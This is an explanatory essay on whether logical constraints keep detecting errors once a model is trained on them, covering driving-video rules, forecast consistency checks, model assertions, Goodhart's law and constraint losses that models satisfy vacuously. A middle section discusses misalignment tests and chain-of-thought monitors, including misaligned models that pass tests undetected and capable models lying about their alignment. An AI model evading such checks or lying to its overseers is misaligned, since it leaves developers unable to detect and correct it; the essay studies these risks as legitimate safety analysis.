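# Whether logical constraints still detect errors after a model has been trained on them

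## Two uses of a logical rule: checking a model and training it

A logical constraint, or rule, is a logical statement that a machine-learning model's outputs must satisfy if they are correct. Many rules have the form "if P then Q", and a short program can usually test them without knowing the right answer. People use rules to find mistakes in a finished model's outputs, or build them into training so that the model learns to satisfy them. Training on a rule can make it less useful for finding mistakes, because the model may pass either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that don't violate the rule.

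### Three rules

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical rules for labelling objects in driving videos. For each object it detects, a model chooses from 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "red traffic light". One rule is that if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A model that labels an object only "crossing" and "bus" breaks this rule. They kept only rules that held for every hand-labelled object, so they left out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians don't always do.

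Other rules relate the answers to different questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo 175 such pairs of questions, for instance whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and whether they will hold half or fewer. GPT-4's answers missed the required sum by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's did on 52.6%. Nobody can yet check the Senate forecasts against the outcome. But whenever the two probabilities in a pair don't sum to one, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

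The last example is that an object tracked through a video should keep its class from one frame to the next. Kang, Guibas and colleagues give the example of a car that should not turn into a truck in *Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*. Changing classes contributed to a fatal crash on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car under automated control hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It reclassified her as an unknown object at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2. Her class then alternated several times before becoming "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. With each change the software dropped her tracking history, so it kept failing to predict that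 she would walk into the car's path. The crash had other causes too, including a safety operator who was looking down at her phone. But a few lines of code comparing each class with the previous one could have flagged the inconsistency about four seconds before the impact.

The same case shows that the rule is weak, because the software could have obeyed it by wrongly calling her a vehicle in every frame.

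Fluri and colleagues give the general form. If some inputs stand in a relation P, then the true answers to them stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

For the Senate questions, P is "the second question negates the first" and Q is "the two probabilities sum to one". The true answers are unknown, so the checker tests Q on the model's answers instead. If Q fails, at least one answer is wrong, but passing the test doesn't show that any single answer is right. The driving rules also leave many wrong answers undetected. Their 41 labels have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, of which the 243 rules admit 4,985,868, and only one of those is right for any given object. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, makes the same point that a language model can agree with itself and still have its facts wrong.

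### The two pipelines

A *violation* is an output, or a set of outputs, that breaks a rule. A *monitor* is a check on a model's outputs or internals that flags likely errors without changing the model. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are errors. Its *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of the model's errors that it flags. A *constraint loss* is a training penalty that grows as the model's outputs depart from a rule.

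Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.5. These probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.4, so the violation score is 0.4. Checking the model and training it both start from this score.

| Step | The rule as a monitor | The rule as a training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The program computes a violation of 0.4 | The program computes a violation of 0.4 |
| Use of the score | 0.4 is above a threshold of, say, 0.2, so the monitor flags the pair | Training adds 0.4, times some weight, to the model's loss |
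| What happens next | A person or another program looks into the pair | Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the score |
| The model afterwards | Unchanged: 0.9 and 0.5 | Changed: for example 0.7 and 0.3 |

Training gives 0.7 and 0.3 if it lowers both answers equally until they sum to one. If the event then does not happen, the first forecast has improved, from 0.9 to 0.7, and the second has got worse, from 0.5 to 0.3. The penalty has slightly improved the pair overall, cutting the summed squared error from 1.06 to 0.98. But the 0.7 forecast is still bad, and the rule can no longer detect it because the answers now sum to one.

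In practice a constraint loss rarely stands alone. Giunchiglia and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss for getting the labels right:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · Σᵢ (1 − t(rᵢ))

Here t(rᵢ) measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the outputs satisfy rule i, and α sets the weight of the rules against the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models on consistency, also recommends combining the consistency term with an ordinary loss to rule out trivial solutions. For example, a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question never breaks the negation rule. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its outputs, the rule is built into the reward. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) does this for language models that judge whether a case complies with a set of rules. The reward depends on how well the verdict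 on the whole set fits the verdicts the model gave on each rule separately before training.

Adding a penalty does not guarantee that violations go away. The six video models that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Training with the constraint loss usually made them a little more accurate. The best model's mean average precision, a standard score for object detection that runs from 0 to 100, rose from 30.78 to 31.78. But the share of predictions that broke a rule never fell significantly, so a monitor using the rules would flag about as many predictions as before. By contrast, *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reports a significant drop in inconsistency for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. It uses logical rules to measure the models' inconsistency, then turns the same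 rules into a training loss. Researchers therefore need to measure whether violations have disappeared after training before they consider what their absence means.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also got full compliance without any training. A solver took each prediction that broke a rule and flipped as few labels as possible until all 243 rules held. This made all six models slightly less accurate. Accuracy held up only when the solver took into account how reliable the model was on each label. I would not read much into differences this small, but they suggest that making predictions obey the rules doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, even when the model's parameters are unchanged.

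### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early project that used the same rules for several purposes. The idea came from ordinary software, where programmers write assertions, short statements that must hold at a given point in a program, and get a warning when one fails. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error seems to be, with zero meaning no apparent error. None of the project's assertions needed more than 60 lines of code.

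They tried assertions on four tasks:

- In television news, a face that stays in the same place within a scene should keep the same identity, gender and hair colour.
- In footage from a street camera, vehicles should not flicker in and out of view or appear for a moment and vanish, and three vehicle boxes should not heavily overlap.
- In a self-driving data set, objects found by laser scanner (lidar) should match those found by camera.
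- In heart recordings, the diagnosis should not switch from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to call atrial fibrillation.

To measure precision, they randomly sampled 50 of the cases each assertion had flagged and checked them by hand. Depending on the assertion, between 88% and 100% contained a real error by the model. The usual alternative, looking for cases where the model is unsure, would have missed some of these errors. On the street video, assertions found mistakes among boxes at the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. Such rules are appealing as monitors in large part because they do not depend on the model's own estimate of its reliability.

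An assertion can have high precision and still detect few of the errors. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 frames of the street video from a commercial labelling firm and treated the human labellers as if they were a model. They checked the 469 resulting boxes by hand and found 32 with the wrong class. An assertion that a tracked object keeps its label caught four of the 32. The sample is small and contains people's errors rather than a model's, but it is one of the few cases where the missed errors could be counted. Measuring recall requires finding every error in the data first, as Kang and colleagues note in the later paper.

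### Log it, label it or penalise it

When an assertion flags a violation, the system can log it to a dashboard or take corrective action, such as switching off an autopilot. Neither response changes the model or which of its errors violate the rule.

Another option is to have a person label the flagged cases correctly and then train the model on those labels. Kang and colleagues built an algorithm to select the cases. After each round of retraining, it identifies which assertions now fire less often and draws more of the next batch from cases those assertions flag, favouring the severe ones. On the street video, it reached a target accuracy of 62 with 40% fewer labels than either random selection or selection by the model's uncertainty, though they ran that experiment only twice because labels were expensive. On the heart recordings, where there was only one assertion to draw on, it mostly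 did no better than selection by uncertainty. With this method, the rule affects which cases are labelled, but the model learns from the person's labels. If the model has called a truck "car, car, truck" over three frames, the person labels it "truck" in all three.

The third option is to penalise the violation itself, as a constraint loss does. No one supplies the right answer for the flagged case, so "truck, truck, truck" and "car, car, car" both bring the penalty to zero, whichever is correct. Only this option trains the model on the rule, and Kang and colleagues did not try it.

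They also tried an approach in between, in which the program automatically proposes corrections for some assertions. It replaces a class that differs from the rest with the most common one, or fills in a missing vehicle from the frames on either side. Training on these corrections, with no human labels, raised the score on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 and on the self-driving data from 10.6 to 14.1. Accuracy on the heart recordings rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. So a rule can give a model correct labels to learn from, as long as the model is already right in most frames. For the truck above, the majority vote gives "car, car, car", and the model then trains on a wrong label that satisfies the rule. The gains suggest that this was not the usual case in these data. The paper does not report whether the assertions were still as good at finding errors in the retrained models.

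Kang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of assertion violations as a starting heuristic for choosing what to label. They argue that if every violation marks a real error, a model with no violations has stopped making the kinds of error that the assertions specify. This is correct, but the model may still make other errors. For example, a model that never changes its label for a truck may still label it a car every time. When people supply the labels, there is good reason to believe that violations disappear because the model learned what trucks look like. When training penalises violations directly, they can also disappear because the model settled on the same wrong answer everywhere. The count is zero in both cases, so it is unclear how much evidence a passed check still provides once the model has been trained to pass it.

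## What a passed check tells you, before and after training

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. A rule flags 120 of the wrong ones and none of the 800 correct ones, because every correct output satisfies it. Then 880 outputs pass, and 80 of those (9.1%) are wrong. An output picked at random from the original 1,000 has a 20% chance of being wrong, so one that passes the check is a little less than half as likely to be wrong.

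### Bayes' rule for a check

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general version. Write w for the share of outputs that are wrong, d for the detection rate, and f for the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the rule flags. Then

P(wrong | pass) = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

In the example w is 0.2, d is 0.6 and f is 0, which gives 0.08/0.88, or 9.1%. The formula is simpler in odds:

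odds of an error after a pass = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The odds that an output is wrong start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, and multiplying by 0.4 brings them to 1 to 10. The multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is the rate at which wrong outputs pass divided by the rate at which correct ones pass. If it is 1, a pass is no evidence either way.

A violation has its own formula:

P(wrong | violation) = wd / [wd + (1 − w)f]

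When f is zero this equals 1, whatever the values of w and d. So a violation of a logically necessary rule proves an error, however the model was trained. A forecaster whose probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 1.4 has made a mistake, even if its developers trained it on the negation rule.

Rules that nearly all, but not all, correct outputs satisfy, such as "Pedestrians should cross at crossings", are less safe because they flag some correct outputs as errors. A penalty for breaking that rule would push a model to mislabel people who cross elsewhere, even if it had labelled them correctly before. The rest of this section assumes a rule that every correct output satisfies.

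### The same count from two different models

Suppose developers then train the model on the rule until none of the 1,000 outputs violates it. The detection rate is now zero and the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing the check doesn't change the probability that an output is wrong. That probability depends on what happened to the 120 errors the rule used to flag.

| | Wrong outputs | Flagged | Wrong among those that pass |
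|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 120 | 80 of 880 (9.1%) |
| After training, if it corrected the 120 | 80 | 0 | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| After training, if it only reshaped the 120 to pass | 200 | 0 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The violation count is zero in both of the last two rows, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Training could also correct a share c of the 120 and reshape the rest, which would make the error rate 20% − 12% × c. In that case, c has to be at least 10/11, or about 91%, for the trained model's outputs to be as reliable as the ones that passed before training.

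Whether that is the right bar depends on what developers would otherwise do with the flagged outputs. If they can discard them, training has to reach 91% accuracy to match the monitor. If a person corrects each flagged output, the monitor brings the error rate to 8%, the same as the best row for training, but requires 120 reviews per 1,000 outputs. If the system must act on every output without review, the untrained model is wrong 20% of the time, and any error that training genuinely corrects is an improvement.

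The table also assumes that training doesn't change the other 880 outputs. Training may teach the model something general that fixes some of the 80 undetected errors, or it may turn correct answers into wrong ones that fit the rule better. The error rate can therefore be below 8% or above 20% after training.

The uncertainty is smaller if some violations survive training. If 30 of the 120 remain, each is still a proven error, and between 80 and 170 of the 970 passing outputs are wrong (8.2% to 17.5%). The range widens as more violations disappear, so larger drops in violations are harder to interpret.

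A small labelled sample is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. A person checking 100 randomly chosen outputs would expect to find about 8 errors in one case and about 20 in the other, give or take three or four. This only works where someone can recognise a right answer. Nobody can do that for forecasts about the US Senate in 2035, and people most want a logical rule to check against in cases like these.

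The same ambiguity arises whenever an optimiser works on a single score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two AI coding agents repeatedly revised programs for processing recordings of Quran recitation. A higher score could come from a better algorithm or from one that had memorised more of the evaluation data. To tell these apart, the experimenters had to run a second study, in which the agents optimised on about 60% of the data and the experimenters scored the final programs on the rest.

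### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin's reformulation, which Marilyn Strathern popularised. In machine learning the measure is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property people care about. Here the proxy is the violation count and the property is correctness.

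*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on it partly selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom can't play.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the correlation no longer holds.
- Causal: the two go together, but changing the proxy directly doesn't change the goal.
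- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy.

Reshaped errors, which remain after training but no longer violate the constraints, fit the causal mechanism best. Before training, the model's mistakes caused the violations. Training acts on the violations directly, so it can remove them without correcting the mistakes.

The popular wording doesn't distinguish between two outcomes that matter very differently to anyone using the model. The violation count stops being a good measure whether the model ends up with an 8% error rate or a 20% one, but at 8% the model has improved. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study what happens to G as M rises. The good outcome is their *benign* case, in which the correlation between M and G falls to zero but G still rises to its maximum. They prove that this happens when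 G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ. In the *weak* case G stays below its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum.

In their example of the strong case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed: enormous discrepancies are rare but far more common than enormous values of the goal. An extremely high proxy score therefore almost always comes from a large discrepancy, which in this example goes with a low value of the goal. The result applies only loosely to logical rules, because a violation count stops at zero while their proxy can rise without limit. But it shows that a proxy can lose all its information without anything having gone wrong.

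### Selecting by a test, or training to pass it

Developers can also train several models without the check and keep one that passes, which is a middle course between testing a finished model and using the check in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about monitors that read a language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), recounts an argument Matt MacDermott made for this approach in March 2025. His argument was about tests for misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the arithmetic applies to any check.

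MacDermott imagines a list of ideas for training an aligned model, 10% of which work, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, in the sense that for every misaligned model that fails it, another with very similar parameters passes.

Suppose developers pick ideas at random, train a model on each without using the test, and discard every model that fails. Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, and 9 of those pass as well. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

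Alternatively, they can add a penalty to the training loss when the model fails the test. MacDermott expects the resulting model to pass and to have about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. Models that would have failed the test would still be misaligned, but the test would no longer detect them.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by, without warning, to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob's winner could pass it without knowing French because the poster gave the phrase in advance.

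The 50% follows from the set-up by Bayes' rule, because drawing models at random and keeping those that pass is the same as conditioning on a pass. The 10% is a judgement about gradient descent. MacDermott says the question is not quite mathematical, because nobody can be sure how the extra penalty changes the path that training takes. He guesses 10% because the misaligned model that passes is so close by.

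For logical rules, we can sometimes see which passing answer is closest. A tracker that labels a truck "car, car, truck" needs one change to reach "car, car, car" and two to reach "truck, truck, truck", so the nearest passing answer is wrong. If it starts from "truck, truck, car", the nearest passing answer is right. This suggests the pessimistic guess is most plausible where the model was mostly wrong to begin with. However, gradient descent changes parameters rather than labels, so it may not lead to the nearest passing answer.

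MacDermott accepts that his numbers may be too optimistic, since aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten and real tests much worse. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. His narrower aim was to answer the view that developers who detect misalignment can only halt development or train against the detector. Selection is a third option, and its value depends on the base rate and the quality of the test. Combining two tests as good as the one in his main example would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but only if they fail independently, so that a misaligned model that passes one is no more likely to pass the other.

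### When training on the test still wins

A reply to MacDermott accepts his use of Bayes' rule and disputes the conclusion that selection is always better. It writes the rule in odds:

odds of aligned after a pass = (how often aligned models pass ÷ how often misaligned models pass) × odds of aligned before the test

This holds for every way of training. Training on the test can change both factors, making the test less informative but aligned models more common, so the product of the two is what matters.

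With MacDermott's numbers, selection gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Suppose training on the test makes it worthless, so that every model passes and the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds after a pass are then the same as the odds before it, so training on the test beats selection if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. If the test keeps some value after training, a smaller share is enough. With a likelihood ratio of 3, it only has to exceed 25%. The 91% threshold in the example of 1,000 outputs comes from the same calculation.

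The reply describes how training on a bad test might raise the base rate from 10% to over 50%. Suppose the test is to ask a model whether it is aligned. A capable model can lie, so its answer at the end of training is weak evidence. Early on, the model may be too weak to fake an answer, and pressure to pass may shape its values before they become fixed. In that case, the test has already helped align the model by the time its results stop being informative. The reply also points out that the existence of a nearby misaligned model that passes does not determine where gradient descent goes, because the rest of the training loss matters too. If the ordinary loss is much lower for models that fail the test, a small penalty for failing changes little, but if it is about the same for models that pass and models that fail, a small penalty can be enough to turn detectable misalignment into undetectable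 misalignment.

This argument is conditional, and the reply offers no measurements. It shows that MacDermott's 10% cannot be taken for granted, which he had more or less said himself. It also describes how a test could be worse than useless. If the test rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a dishonest model can deny everything, while an honest model with small flaws will confess to some. If misaligned models therefore pass more often than aligned ones, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and developers would do better to take the first model they train than to select by this test.

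Selection also costs money. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so developers need 5.6 training runs on average to get one. At $10 billion a run, the figure the reply uses for a large future model, the 4.6 discarded runs cost $46 billion. Developers who can afford only three runs have a 55% chance that none of them passes. If none passes, they must stop or release a model that failed, which has about a 1% chance of being aligned. With a budget that small, raising the share of good models matters more than keeping the test informative. Developers who use logical rules rarely face such a harsh choice, because discarding a flagged output or retraining a small vision model is cheap.

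David Matolcsi raised a different problem in a comment on MacDermott's post. The calculation treats each idea as having an independent 10% chance of working. But the chances are likely to be correlated, because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there would be a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does.

- If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before.
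- If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%.
- If two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%.

Each failure is evidence that no idea works, so it also lowers the chance that later models are aligned. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if every model is misaligned, so on average their chance of ending up with an aligned model is back at 10%. With independent ideas, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned no matter how many failed before it. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between, so any report of a pass has to include a record of the failed attempts. Selection is also useful only when some ideas work and others don't, which is less likely when the ideas are correlated.

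### How repeated selection wears a test out

Selection puts less pressure on a test than gradient descent does, because selection can only choose among models or outputs that the existing process already produces, while gradient descent uses the test to build new ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both kinds of pressure. They used a large reward model, which scores a language model's answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored them.

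One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which updates the model itself. To track how far each moved from the original model they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When the best of several answers is picked, divergence grows very slowly with the number of answers sampled. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a divergence of about 6 units, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the result of the last one, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

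Under both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal divergence, the relation between proxy and true score looked similar. This is some evidence against treating selection as inherently safe. Selection may do less harm partly because people usually apply little optimization pressure with it. MacDermott's scheme applies especially little, since it takes the first model that scores above a threshold instead of searching for the highest score.

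There is also a limit to what any amount of pressure can extract from a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may spend. Once K passes log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks making things worse. The pattern held for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. A logical rule has a similar ceiling. In the example of 1,000 outputs it bears on 120 of the 200 errors, and however hard developers press on it, the rule itself contains nothing about the other 80.

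The account so far assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier scores, but developers use those scores to choose their next experiment, so information about the test leaks into the models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound how much this leakage can increase the risk of a misleading result. Suppose a test set has a probability of at most β of being misleading about any one model chosen in advance. After developers have received k bits of feedback from it, the bound rises to 2ᵏ × β, because they could have received 2ᵏ different messages, and each could have led them to a different model. With ten bits of feedback, a bound of one in a million rises to about one in a thousand.

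According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the worst error in the estimated scores of k models on n test items grows as √(log k / n) if the models are fixed in advance. It can grow as √(k / n) if developers choose each model after seeing earlier scores. With 50,000 items and 1,000 models, these errors are about 1 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constants.

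Results in practice have been better than these worst cases. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. This single bit of feedback worked at least as well as full numerical scores. For a test set of 5,000 items and 50 attempts, they could guarantee that measured accuracy was within about 5 percentage points of true accuracy, even after seven improvements. But when they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. How quickly a test becomes unreliable therefore depends heavily on how much of it the optimiser can see and how hard it tries to raise the score.

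A common precaution is to keep the final check out of the search. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of AI research agents, scores candidates on one set of data during the search, then picks the final one using another set that is hidden from both the agents and the search process.

New test items solve the problem of choosing models that suit the particular items in the test. But if a model has learned to satisfy a rule by making consistent mistakes, such as calling every truck a car, it will satisfy the rule on new items too. Developers can end up with such a model without adding the rule to the loss, if they repeatedly choose the training recipe that gives the fewest violations. To find the model's errors, they need correct labels or a different check that doesn't fail in the same places. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that what matters is how much the failures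 of proxies used for evaluation overlap with the failures of those used in training.

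## How a rule becomes a loss, and how a model can satisfy it without learning it

A model's answers either satisfy the rule "if P then Q" or violate it, but gradient descent requires a loss, a number that changes slightly when the answers change slightly. Researchers have several ways of turning a rule into a loss, and with most of them a model can often reduce the loss fastest by no longer predicting P. A model satisfies the rule *vacuously* when it does so by making P false, without learning Q.

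### From "if P then Q" to a probability

In logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a model gives P a probability p = 0.3 and Q a probability q = 0.1, and we treat the two as independent.

| P | Q | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | No |
| False | True | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Yes |
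| False | False | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.73, and 0.70 of that comes from the two cases in which P is false.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn this probability into a loss by taking minus its logarithm. For any rule over yes-or-no outputs, the *semantic loss* is, up to a constant factor,

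−log Σ (probability of each combination of outputs that satisfies the rule)

For "if P then Q" this comes to

−log(1 − p(1 − q))

which is about 0.31 in the example and falls to zero when the rule is certain to hold. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant factor, no other function meets a short list of axioms. One consequence is that two wordings of the same rule always get the same loss. Another is that making a rule stricter never lowers its loss. But the formula adds up all the satisfying combinations without regard to which of them is correct.

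A model can still learn a good deal from the loss. Xu and colleagues used the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class, which pushes a model towards a confident answer on images without labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 100 labelled images reached 78.5% accuracy without the rule and 98.4% with it. The labels covered all ten digits equally, so the network could learn from them which confident answer was right. Researchers have since applied semantic loss to language models.

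### Which way the gradient points

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each quantity against its slope. The slopes of the semantic loss are

- in p: (1 − q)/(1 − p(1 − q)) = 0.9/0.73 ≈ 1.23
- in q: −p/(1 − p(1 − q)) = −0.3/0.73 ≈ −0.41

Gradient descent therefore pushes P down three times as hard as it pushes Q up. If it changed the two probabilities directly, in small steps, it would stop at p = 0 and q ≈ 0.15. The loss would then be zero, even though the model would have learned almost nothing about Q.

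The ratio of the push on P to the push on Q is (1 − q)/p, so the push on P is stronger whenever p and q add up to less than 1. A model that starts at p = 0.95 and q = 0.5 ends near p = 0.81 and q = 1, which is presumably what whoever wrote the rule wanted. The same loss can therefore teach Q or suppress P, depending on what the model already predicts.

In a real network the imbalance is often worse, because training adjusts the raw scores that the last layer converts into probabilities. The conversion is flat near 0 and 1, so a probability close to zero barely changes when its score does. The ratio measured on the scores is (1 − p)/q, which is 7 in the example. If p is 0.5 and the model has learned never to predict Q, so that q is 0.001, the ratio is 500. This matters for any class without labelled examples, because ordinary training on the other classes drives its probability towards zero.

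### DL2 and the fuzzy logics

Semantic loss becomes expensive for complicated rules, because a program has to account for every satisfying combination. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, avoid this by translating a rule piece by piece:

- "t is at most t′" becomes max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which t is too large.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product.
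- "Not A" becomes the opposite comparison, which then goes through the same steps.

The loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. If "not P" means that p is at most 0 and "Q" means that q is at least 1, then the loss for "not P, or Q" is p(1 − q). At p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the loss is 0.27, and its slopes are 0.9 in p and −0.3 in q, the same three-to-one ratio.

DL2 can also search for inputs outside the training set that break the rule, and train the model on those. This helps the rule hold over a wider range of inputs, but the model can still satisfy it by making P false on the new inputs.

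Fuzzy logic, which is older, gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and defines "and", "or" and "if … then" as arithmetic on those values. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which covers both DL2 and the fuzzy logics, notes that the fuzzy ones are the best studied of the family. There are many fuzzy versions of "if P then Q". They agree when P and Q are each fully true or fully false, but for values in between they can push a model in very different directions. The table shows five of them at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1.

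| Version | Truth value of "if P then Q" | At p = 0.3, q = 0.1 | Push on P, downwards | Push on Q, upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − p + pq | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − p + q, but at most 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Kleene–Dienes | the larger of 1 − p and q | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | q/p, or 1 if p ≤ q | 0.33 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gödel | q, or 1 if p ≤ q | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

The Reichenbach value is the probability from the first table, so minus its logarithm is the semantic loss for this rule.

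### Ravens

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, argue against choosing a version that mostly raises Q. Their example is the rule that all ravens are black. Suppose a model reports a raven that isn't black. The object might be a black raven, a non-black thing that isn't a raven, a black thing that isn't a raven, or an exceptional raven that the model described correctly. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so without other information the most likely mistake is calling the object a raven, and the correct repair is to lower P.

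Van Krieken and colleagues tested this on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images. The rules related digits to one another, for example that if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit. The researchers could use the remaining labels, which the model never saw, to check how much of the gradient pushed in the right direction. Without any rules, the model recognised 95.0% of test digits.

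| Version | Test accuracy | Share of gradient that raises Q | Correct when raising Q | Correct when lowering P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 96.9% | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | 7% | – |

The two versions that mainly raised Q did worse than using no rules, because Q was usually false. With Reichenbach, 92% of the gradient lowered P, and 99% of that was correct. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that researchers should embrace this kind of correction. They also propose a smoothed version of Reichenbach, which reached 97.3%.

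These results are a good reason not to treat every fall in P as cheating. But the 99% is an average over all cases, and P is false in most of them. If P is true only 1% of the time, a method that always lowers P is correct 99% of the time but wrong whenever P is true, which is the only time the rule requires Q. In this experiment, the labelled images gave the model some independent evidence about when P was true.

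*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) also gives an example in which the gradient pushes the model in the intended direction. The rule is that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests. A model is 90% confident that one object is a chair and 95% confident that a second object is part of it, but gives the second object only a 50% chance of being a cushion and 10% of being an armrest. The strongest push, 0.77, is towards "cushion", while the push against "chair" is 0.43. Most of the correction goes to the conclusion because the model was already confident about the premise.

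### When the premise disappears

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, show how common cases can outweigh rare ones. They built a small data set of blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars, with labels for the shapes but not the colours. They trained a network with the Reichenbach version of one rule, "if blue, then circle". The network predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training on the rule it no longer predicted blue for anything.

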